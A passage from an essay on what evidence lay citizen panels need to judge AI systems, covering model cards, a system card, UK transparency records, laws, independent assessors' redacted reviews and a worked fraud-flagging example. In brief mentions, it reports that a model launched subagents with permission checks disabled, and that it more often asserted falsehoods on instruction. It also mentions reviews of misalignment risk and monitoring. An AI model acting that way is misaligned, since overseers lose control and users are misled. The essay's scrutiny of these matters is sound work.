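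The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. Amazon, which they also class as a seller to businesses, scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee openness. A hospital is also a business customer, and it can ask a supplier for test results before it signs a contract and pass them on to its panel.

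### Model cards

Many developers share their models on the website Hugging Face, with a model card describing each one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 of these cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned uses to avoid, but often only superficially. About 20% included anything on interpretability.

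The cards also had 947 different section titles. Information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of them, so anyone comparing two models would first have to work out which sections matched.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mostly from guidelines on AI ethics. Almost all the cards described the model's intended uses. One gave contact details for the developers, and one reported on an audit. None explained how someone could contest a harmful result, how a person could override the model, or what trade-offs the developers had made, such as giving up some accuracy for fairness.

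Ten cards are too few for reliable percentages. But five came from a list of cards that earlier researchers had praised, and the other five described popular models. If these cards lack something, the average card probably lacks it too.

Some of the gaps are reasonable. Developers write model cards mainly for other developers, who will build the model into a product. The developer of a general model can't say which nurse may overrule the model, because each hospital decides that. But this doesn't justify leaving out the developer's own contact details.

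Rankings of companies are a poor substitute for reading the documents. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders, finding about 80% of the information they looked for, but Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last. The two teams assessed different versions of xAI's model against different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks such as weapons, and used three language models to do the scoring. Wan and colleagues also asked about subjects such as data workers' pay and government contracts. Neither set of criteria covers alternatives to using AI, so a company could get full marks on both without helping a panel compare the options.

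### One system card against a panel's questions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations and people it has vetted.

The card is more than 200 pages long, with a four-page summary at the front. About 50 pages assess whether the model behaves as its developers intend, 40 cover its abilities, and 27 cover its welfare. Much of it is written for specialists. The summary reports, for example, that the model launched "subagents" with permission checks disabled.

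*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online review of the card, aims to be broadly readable but still assumes some knowledge of system cards. It advises confused readers to ask a chatbot and recommends Fable among others, so a juror who followed this advice could end up asking the model to explain its own safety report.

Suppose a hospital wants to build its medicines chatbot on Fable 5.1, and a panel consults the model's card to answer its questions. The card contains little about purpose, because Fable is for general use and the hospital has to decide what the chatbot is for. The card refers to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and sets extra requirements for high-risk uses.

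The card is most helpful on what could go wrong, with sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and social bias. Its summary also reports that when Anthropic asked the model factual questions without letting it look anything up, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The hospital should take this finding seriously, because someone asking about a dose might prefer a chatbot that admits it doesn't know.

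Anthropic tested the model on general factual questions, and the hospital's chatbot might be able to consult a list of approved medicines, so the hospital would still have to run its own test. The card has a short section on health care with results from two tests, but no developer can know how a chatbot would compare with a particular hospital's telephone line.

No heading in the card's table of contents covers alternatives, who benefits, or who is responsible for harm. The introduction names Anthropic's Irish company as the model's provider in Europe and directs readers to a support page, so a patient would know where to write but not necessarily who would pay compensation.

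Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, although outside testers also took part. It discloses several faults, including that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert something false if it judges the harm to be low. The hospital would write the chatbot's standing instructions, so a panel could reasonably ask to see them.

The card was out of date within ten weeks, because Anthropic replaced the model with a faster and cheaper one on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a jury had met from September to December, as the Irish one did in 2024, the model would have changed partway through its deliberations. The new version has its own system card, which appears to have much the same structure, judging by the section numbers Mowshowitz cites in a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

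The November announcement does give a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word. If a patient's question and the hospital's instructions came to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500, the exchange would cost 3.6 cents. The full cost of the service also includes the software around the model and the pharmacists who check its answers.

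Shorter cards are not necessarily better. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's "giant doorstops" with OpenAI's card for that model, which he found stingy.

### Government records

A public body's record of how it uses AI is closer to what a panel has to judge than a model card is. UK public bodies publish these records using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* applies it to "algorithmic tools", a deliberately broad term for products, applications and devices that use complex algorithms to help with a specific problem. A record therefore describes a tool used for a particular purpose, whereas a model card may describe a model with thousands of possible uses.

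Each record has two tiers, like the notices people designed in the British workshops on public algorithms. The first is a short description for everyone. The template page, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021, updated May 2025), splits the second tier into eight sheets and mentions campaign groups, journalists, researchers and other public bodies as readers. Officials have to name the person responsible for the tool and describe its benefits, the process it replaced and the alternatives they considered. They also have to explain how staff review its results and how people can appeal, and lay panels asked about nearly all of these details.

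Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues explain in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* that the standard became mandatory for central government in 2024. Departments then had until the end of 2025 to publish a record of every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. They met this target, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, and by April 2026 the government had published 125 records.

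The target excluded the public bodies associated with each department. It also didn't cover councils, which aren't part of central government, so a panel advising a council may find no record of the tool it is considering. Departments had to identify their own tools, so meeting the target doesn't show that they listed them all.

A count of records also doesn't measure how good the answers are. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records set out how departments use reliable data and manage risks effectively. But each public body describes its own tool, so a panel would want someone else to confirm that the data are reliable.

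Australia's experience shows that requiring publication may not be enough. Since February 2025, most federal departments and agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. Researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of these statements were hard to find or not very informative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

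### Which questions have published answers

The table compares this material with the types of question lay panels asked. Counts out of 13 companies come from Wan and colleagues, counts out of ten cards from Puhlfürß and colleagues, and counts out of 100 cards from Mamirov and colleagues.

| Type of question | Where an answer can be found | How often it is given |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and need | Model card; UK record | Almost all of 10 cards give intended uses, but not why anyone needs the model |
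| Who benefits | Launch announcement; UK record | On average, companies met 29% of the indicators on use and impact |
| What could go wrong, and who bears the risk | System card; UK record | 9 of 13 companies list risks; 4 of 13 published risk test results at release |
| Alternatives | UK record | None of the 100 indicators covers this |
| Evidence and uncertainty | System card | 12 of 13 publish ability tests; 2 of 13 let outsiders repeat them |
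| Control and liability | Terms of use; purchase contract; UK record | 13 of 13 publish terms of use; none of 10 cards explains how to seek redress |
| Information, labelling and choice | UK record; notice to the person affected | 125 UK records by April 2026; none of 10 cards explains how people learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Ethical limits | Acceptable use policy | 13 of 13 list prohibited uses |
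| How the technology works | Model card | Over 90 of 100 cards describe the model's design; 5 of 13 companies do so in detail |

The UK record appears in six of the nine rows, more than any other document, because its template is about a particular use. But hardly any products have one, and the 125 records are few compared with the number of models on Hugging Face.

Two of the rows make disclosure look more complete than it is. All 13 companies publish terms of use, which usually explain how liability is divided between the developer, its business customers and users. But a patient who never signed anything needs to know what the hospital owes them, and the terms between the hospital and its supplier may not settle that. Similarly, a list of prohibited uses covers only what the company won't allow, so it can't answer the Norwegian panel's question about how far society should allow people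 to manipulate life.

Technical descriptions of models are common on Hugging Face but much rarer among the 13 companies, which include the makers of the most widely used chatbots. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Panels seldom asked about these details, so this gap matters less to them than the missing risk tests.

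### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with penalties to follow a year later. Wan and colleagues find that the Act requires these developers to make little information public. The main exception is a summary of training data, which every developer must publish. Other documentation goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act only encourages developers to consider publishing this documentation. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it.

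Wan and colleagues think the law had barely affected the 2025 scores, and they expect the biggest improvement in information about training data. This modest estimate of the code's effects is more believable because one of the paper's lead authors helped to write the code and might be expected to speak well of it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that gives its intended uses and summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

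New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

These laws would help a panel on extreme dangers more than a panel on a hospital's purchase. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An eye-screening machine that missed the same disease in 500 people at separate appointments would not qualify, because the misses would not be a single incident. The machine is also far too small to be a frontier model. The emphasis on catastrophe may partly explain why system cards have so much on biological weapons and so little on who pays when an ordinary answer is wrong. Anthropic's card refers to both SB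 53 and the EU code as rules the company must meet.

### Why companies withhold information

Wan and colleagues recorded the reasons companies gave for not answering. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google declined to disclose information for 30 and gave more specific reasons for some. It said details of computing power and design could reveal trade secrets or help attackers copy its models, and details of training data could help people plant harmful material in that data. It also treated the total cost of building a model as confidential.

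The argument about trade secrets is strongest for information that citizens rarely request. Jurors don't need to know how many processors Google used or what a model cost to build, though they do need to know what a hospital would pay for it. Training data is a harder case, because jurors considering the eye-screening machine would want to know the ages and ancestry of the patients in the photographs, and whether any were Australian. The company could publish a table of these numbers without releasing any photographs or explaining how it trained the model.

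IBM met all 34 indicators on what went into its model, and disclosed that the model cost about $10 million to build. This shows that a company can publish such information and stay in business, but Google might lose more by doing so, because IBM's model is small and IBM uses openness to attract business customers.

Security is a good reason to withhold instructions for bypassing a safeguard, but a weaker reason to hide that the safeguard sometimes fails. A developer could tell a panel, for example, that testers bypassed the safeguard in 3 of 100 attempts, without revealing what the testers typed. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, already describe in general terms how they protect their models from theft, so they evidently think some openness about security is safe.

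Legal exposure more directly affects whether companies publish what citizens ask about. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish few risk results partly because harmed customers could use them in court. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. By contrast, terms of use can help a company defend itself, and all 13 companies publish them. This explanation fits the counts, but no company gave it as a reason, and risk tests are expensive to run, which could also explain why few results are published. If the legal explanation is right, asking developers to be more open won't achieve much, and a hospital would do better to require the results in its contract.

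Some companies don't have the information. IBM and Writer say they know little about how their business customers use their models, and Google says there is no standard way to measure environmental effects. Others don't want to do the work. Ten of the 23 companies Wan and colleagues contacted do not appear in the index, and one said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

These reasons don't apply to the hospital's own information. Whatever the developer decides, the hospital can publish how long patients wait for a specialist, how many miss their eye checks and what a visiting clinic would cost. It may need the supplier's consent to publish the liability clause in their contract, and should ask for that consent before signing.

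## Who selects, checks and withholds the information

A hospital can get its supplier's test results and give them to the jurors, but the jurors can't photograph a thousand retinas to check them. They have to rely on whoever chose the witnesses and whoever examined the supplier's claims, and they may never learn what those people left out.

### Choosing the witnesses

Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, interviewed all seven witnesses from the Scottish wind farm juries and compared those juries with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment. They rank five ways of choosing witnesses, from least to most preferable:

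1. The body that commissions the panel recommends them.
2. An oversight board recommends them.
3. Participants decide how to find and select them.
4. Participants choose from a menu of people who have agreed to appear.
5. Participants name the people to approach.

Whoever chooses the witnesses has power over what the public hears. A hospital that already wants an eye-screening machine can influence the discussion by not inviting an optometrist who thinks visiting specialists would do more good, even if it never tells the witnesses what to say.

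But the methods at the top of the scale are hardest for beginners, who often can't tell what they need to find out and therefore who could explain it. Roberts and colleagues cite Carson and Schecter's warning that such people may pick witnesses who already agree with them. The British panel on plant biotechnology still had this problem at its second preparatory weekend.

Some organisers address this difficulty by letting jurors choose witnesses in stages. In New South Wales, the organisers of an inquiry into energy chose the first day's speakers and the jurors chose the second day's. In South Australia in 2016, a jury of 50 considering the nuclear industry picked witnesses from a list of 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. A second jury of 350 had a list of 200 candidates, including 40 added by jurors. A panel on AI could do the same only if it meets with witnesses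 more than once, which the Scottish juries did not.

Willing witnesses are hard to find. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven, and one of the seven was a member of the project's own oversight board, chosen because nobody else would come. The organisers had invited several women, but none gave evidence. In New Brunswick, organisers approached 34 people, also for seven places.

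None of the projects paid witnesses for their time, so those who came usually had another reason to take part. All three who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. An AI supplier can likewise send a salaried employee, while a patients' group has to find a volunteer. Five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment unnecessary or inappropriate, and one said it "compromises your position". But if the organisers paid every witness the same fee, that seems a much smaller threat to independence than a salary from the supplier.

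Calling a witness neutral doesn't solve the problem either. The Scottish jurors found the introductory speaker helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted his neutrality, and one witness complained that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". On a panel about AI, the person who explains what AI is will probably influence how the jurors understand everything they hear afterwards, so somebody who disagrees should be able to respond.

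The organisers also asked the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did. Some then made claims they couldn't support. Each witness told the researchers that their own evidence was sound and other people's was not, and three wanted the organisers to screen the evidence. Screening would catch some errors, but it would also give the organisers another way to filter what jurors hear. They could instead require a source for every figure and publish recordings of the testimony, so that people outside the room can object.

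### Whether organisers settle the result

Even when a panel chooses all its own witnesses, someone else has usually set the question. Wallace warns of the limits of the consensus conference as a form of citizen participation in *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, and Bogner (2012) takes the criticism further in *The Paradox of Participation Experiments*.

Bogner compares citizen panels with protest. People who blocked railway lines over nuclear power, or signed petitions against modified crops, organised themselves and had demands. Panels on newer technologies often begin with researchers, who recruit the citizens, set up the room and record every word. One German project on the health risks of nanoparticles held three dialogue meetings for citizens, and none came, despite free food and drink. Bogner calls this kind of participation a laboratory experiment, because it has little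 connection with public controversy or with the people a technology affects.

Bogner concludes from a study of two citizens' conferences that members and organisers come to see themselves as jointly responsible for showing that the method works. When they succeed, the conference runs smoothly but doesn't challenge experts' narrow views, which its supporters had hoped it would. If this is right, organisers can't solve the problem just by asking a better question, because the members also help to restrain the discussion.

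Roberts and colleagues quote a reply from the political theorist Brown, who accepts that experts can influence how a panel sees its topic but says that such effects "do not invalidate lay deliberation". These effects are a problem for the panel's designers. The panels on modified food give Brown's view some support, because they were willing to say no or to demand new laws. But those with a narrow topic rarely considered alternatives. Framing seems to limit which options a panel considers more than it determines which of those options the panel prefers.

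Bogner also accepts that whether a panel is a laboratory experiment depends on its setting. The Scottish juries were close to one because no decision depended on them. Roberts and colleagues think this may have discouraged some witnesses. A panel on whether the local hospital should buy a particular machine is less likely to be one if the hospital has promised to respond to the panel's recommendations and lets the panel reword the question at the first meeting.

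### Checking what a developer claims

Outsiders can test an eye-screening machine on their own photographs, but they often need the company's cooperation to test the largest AI models. The law mostly requires developers to give detailed documentation to regulators and business customers, not the public. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. These assessors mainly study catastrophic risks, which few hospital panels would consider, but any panel that relies on a confidential check will face the same difficulties.

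Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to assessors, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published several such conclusions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

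The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Nobody had censored their review, but examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

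METR had much more access for its next assessment, which was also much more heavily redacted. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or three times wouldn't have surprised the staff.

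METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. METR quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

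METR also admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, but outsiders can't examine it. Readers would lose little if the redactions hid only a simple count, provided they trusted the assessor to count correctly.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed. The public version described AI's speed-up of research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below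 two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but only "roughly two" would make a reader wonder whether the company was about to cross a threshold set at two.

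OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of the requests OpenAI granted and refused, and can tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

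| Assessment | What the assessors see | The company's power over the text | What readers learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither | That Anthropic redacted nothing in the review |
| METR, November | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence | Which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss |
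| Transluce, from December | A handful of OpenAI models, selected tests and records | Can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The right to describe these limits has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential to the group's four-month project at OpenAI. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the project to "one part of one model's training", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they know to look carefully at the scope of Apollo's findings when they appear.

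Some critics doubt that such assessors are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time and, as METR discloses, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. In May, however, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. This shows that METR is willing to criticise a company that controls its access, but not whether it would be equally frank about something much more damaging.

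### What a panel can do when evidence is missing

A panel should first find out whether the assessor could have published an unfavourable review. Suppose ten suppliers each hire an honest reviewer, and six of the reviews are favourable. If the suppliers veto three of the four unfavourable reviews, the public sees seven reviews, six of them favourable. The favourable share has risen from 60% to 86%, although nobody has lied. A favourable review is therefore weaker evidence if the supplier could have vetoed it. A critical review published despite the supplier's power to veto it, like METR's in October, is reassuring about the reviewer.

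A redacted report can still give the overall conclusion but hide what a panel most needs to know. Suppose the supplier of the eye-screening machine tested it at 12 clinics, each with the same number of patients who had retinopathy. The machine missed 10 of every 100 such patients at ten clinics, and 28 of every 100 at two rural ones. The supplier publishes only the average, 13 of every 100, and shows the rest to an independent statistician in confidence. The statistician reports that the machine "performs acceptably across all sites".

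"Acceptably" is a judgement for the panel to make. Whether missing 28 cases in every 100 is tolerable depends on what would happen to those patients without the model, and on how people in a remote town feel about getting a worse service than the city. The jurors can't raise either point if they are given only the conclusion.

They would do better if the statistician answered their questions in person. A named assessor can tell them what result would have led to a different verdict, who paid for the work, and whether anything in the hidden figures would worry someone in their position. Confidentiality may rule out some answers, but the statistician could probably reveal that two clinics did much worse than the others without naming them.

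The jurors should also get a written statement of what the supplier withheld and why. METR's notices are a good model because they cover whether the findings depend on the missing evidence. Transluce's promise to list refused requests would be a useful addition. For the eye-screening machine, the statement might read: "The supplier withheld the results for individual clinics, calling them commercially sensitive. The assessor saw them, and her conclusion about rural patients depends on them." Jurors don't need technical knowledge to see that commercial sensitivity is a poor reason for hiding how often a medical device fails.

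A dissenting expert helps most if they have seen the same evidence as the experts they disagree with. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff on the November assessment judged a doubling likely, so presumably some did not. A panel would learn more from one of them than from a critic who had to guess what the redactions covered. The dissenter should respond to particular claims instead of representing a side. All the Scottish witnesses Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the for-and-against format, mostly because the subject had more than two sides. Disagreement can also encourage jurors to think for themselves. Roberts and colleagues quote the political scientist James Fishkin, who observed that people "feel freer to examine the issue" once they know that experts disagree.

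A panel with the right to call for more evidence still can't force a company to hand it over. To give refusal a consequence, the hospital can agree with the panel in advance to treat a claim as unproven if the supplier hasn't supported it by the second weekend. Any outside check should finish before the panel starts. Transluce's pilot takes six weeks, not including OpenAI's review of the report, and most juries would be over by then.

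If some evidence must stay secret, a body with more authority could read it on the panel's behalf. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee on OpenAI's side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. For a medical device, the natural choice would be the regulator, which doesn't depend on the supplier for access.

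### Judging experts instead of the technology

An objection to all these remedies is that jurors may end up judging whether the statistician is honest instead of judging the machine. The panel would then only add public approval to what an expert has already decided. This is the blind deference that worries Lafont, and it would be worse here because the public can't see the evidence either.

Part of the reply is that jurors already relied on experts before any information was redacted. Scottish jurors who had heard plenty of open testimony still wanted an authority to settle whether turbines harm health. The important question is whether the experts are accountable to anyone. Roberts and colleagues borrow a distinction from Moore between technocratic authority, which people accept without question, and critical authority, which experts keep only if it survives public scrutiny. Jurors who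 accept the statistician's figure of 28 in 100 but reject the word "acceptably" are relying on the statistician for the number while deciding for themselves whether it is acceptable.

This reply works well for the eye-screening machine because researchers have an established way to test it. It is weaker when experts have no agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' claims. Cotra, who works at METR but gives a personal view in the essay, wants the evidence itself to be public because safety standards can't develop from judgements that nobody else can examine.

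Cotra's argument is persuasive, and it limits how much a panel should concede. A confidential count can be good enough to act on if a competent statistician did it, but a confidential view on a question that divides the field is still only an opinion, however able the people who hold it. If the case for deploying a system depends on such an opinion, the panel has good reason to refuse deployment, or to allow only uses in which staff would notice a mistake in time to undo it.

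## A document for a citizen panel, with a worked example

A panel can more confidently refuse a system, or insist on a trial, if it has the relevant facts in one place. Amsterdam came close to providing them for Slimme Check ("smart check"), a tool that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the developers gave a detailed presentation at the end of 2021 to an advisory council of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives. The presentation covered the tool's purpose, its data, the tests for bias and the effect on staff's work.

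In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They could object to the use of age because the developers had listed the variables, and to the amount of data because they knew that irregularities were rare. The developers removed some variables and went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

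The council was not a mini-public, and it gave its advice before the pilot, so it had no results from real use.

### Eleven items

The table lists what a document for deliberation should contain and why. Much of the evidence shows only that citizens ask for an item, not that having it improves their judgement, and nobody has tested the complete list on a panel.

| Item | What the document should state | Basis |
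|---|---|---|
| Decision and options | What the panel may recommend, including rejection, and other ways to reach the goal | Panels with a narrow topic rarely compared alternatives |
| Purpose | The problem, its size, and why the organisation wants this system | Lay panels asked for it |
| Gains and errors | Who benefits, and how many people in each group suffer mistakes | Lay panels asked for it; nearly half of respondents chose it in the synthetic biology survey |
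| Performance in the actual setting | Results for the current version, on local cases, with local staff | A housing benefit tool did much worse in use than in its pilot |
| Comparison with present practice | The same counts and costs for the current method and the main alternative | Mostly judgement, though the 2019 jurors did compare AI with people |
| Human role | Who reviews results, what they see, how often they disagree | Participants in the Geneva hospital workshops most often called human review essential |
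| Uncertainty | Ranges, and what nobody has measured | Lay panels asked for it |
| Withheld information | What is missing, why, and whether any conclusion depends on it | Judgement, based on outside assessors' reports |
| Who checked | The checker's name, funding, access and freedom to publish | The Australian jury wanted independent checks |
| Who answers for harm | Who pays, and how to appeal | Control and liability was the largest group of questions on both gene-technology lists |
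| How to stop | What result would end use, who decides, and how quickly | Mostly judgement, though some lay people asked about plans for the unforeseen |

The one-page card that Bogucka and colleagues tested covers several of these items, but not alternatives or cost.

The housing benefit tool best shows why a panel should insist on results from real use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced it to find claimants who might be receiving the wrong amount. In the pilot, two-thirds of the "high risk" cases that staff reviewed were wrong. After three years of real use, only one-third were, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). A panel that relied on the pilot would have expected half as many fruitless reviews as took place. The campaign group estimates that these reviews cost £4.4 million.

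Amsterdam's pilot is harder to interpret. The city's evaluation found that Slimme Check seemed to work better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but could not establish whether it discriminated. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's data, found that the tool mostly led to more investigations and was barely more likely to find applications that deserved investigation. The developers had adjusted the model to remove a bias against people with non-Western nationality. In the pilot, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

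The tool replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. A document should therefore explain how the organisation made any comparison. The fairest method would be to assign some applications at random to the tool and the rest to the old process.

Slimme Check also shows what a stopping rule can look like. The responsible alderman ended development in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, was last edited in September 2025 and marks the tool as "out of use", but it still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do. Every disclosure needs a named person responsible for correcting it when results change.

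### A tool that flags benefit claims

Suppose a benefits office is considering a tool that flags claims for possible fraud. The office receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

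When fraud is rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how many honest people the tool does not flag. The supplier could truthfully advertise this tool as 94.7% accurate, because it sorts 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly. But a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate and catch no fraud.

Other numbers are more useful, but each answers a different question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
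| How much of the fraud does the tool find? | 1,600 of 2,000 cases, or 80 in 100 |
| How likely is the tool to flag an honest claim? | 4,900 of 98,000, or 5 in 100 |
| How likely is a flagged claim to be honest? | 4,900 of 6,500, or about 3 in 4 |
| Is the tool better than checking claims at random? | Yes: 6,500 random checks would find about 130 frauds, not 1,600 |
| How many honest people does the tool flag for each fraud it finds? | About 3 |

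An official who hears "5 in 100" may assume that nearly everyone on the list is a fraudster, when most are honest.

Comparing the tool with random checks overstates its benefit, because few offices choose claims at random. If experienced staff already find 1,500 frauds by checking 6,500 claims they pick themselves, the tool would find only 100 more. The panel needs to know how many frauds staff find now before it can decide whether the tool is worth buying.

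The totals also don't show who is wrongly flagged. Suppose one group, perhaps people who have recently moved house, makes 19,600 of the honest claims, and the tool wrongly flags 9% of them, or 1,764 people. It wrongly flags 4% of the other 78,400 honest claims, or 3,136, for a total of 4,900. The group makes 20% of the honest claims but receives 36% of the wrongful flags.

### How to present the numbers

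Researchers have studied natural frequencies for decades, often with questions like "How many of the people who test positive are ill?" Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people answered correctly when given probabilities and 24% when given counts. They explain the remaining failures by suggesting that many people turn the counts back into probabilities and then fail at a harder calculation.

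The wording matters, but training and visual aids also help, according to evidence that Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. For problems stated in counts, they put the typical success rate at 20 to 50%, depending on the task.

Half or more of readers may fail to work out the answer even from good numbers, so the document should state it: "Of 6,500 flagged claims, 4,900 are honest." The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food safety, also advises stating the frequency of an outcome directly rather than leaving readers to deduce it. A drawing of 100 flagged claimants, with 75 shaded as honest, would help too. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, which covers how to explain the risk of broken bones, cites evidence that such pictures improve understanding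 even among people who are very poor with numbers.

Natural frequencies may be less suitable when one test follows another. Because of this concern, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) tested an alternative on medical and psychology students in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. Fraud detection usually has two steps, because an official reviews what the tool flags. The document can make these steps easier to follow by tracking the same people through both.

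For example, suppose officials review all 6,500 flagged claims. They refuse 1,440 of the 1,600 fraudulent ones, letting 160 through, and 98 of the 4,900 honest ones. The panel can then see that the whole system stops 1,440 frauds, makes 4,802 honest people wait, and denies 98 honest people money they should receive. The tool's own error rates would not show the last two figures.

### What the numbers leave open

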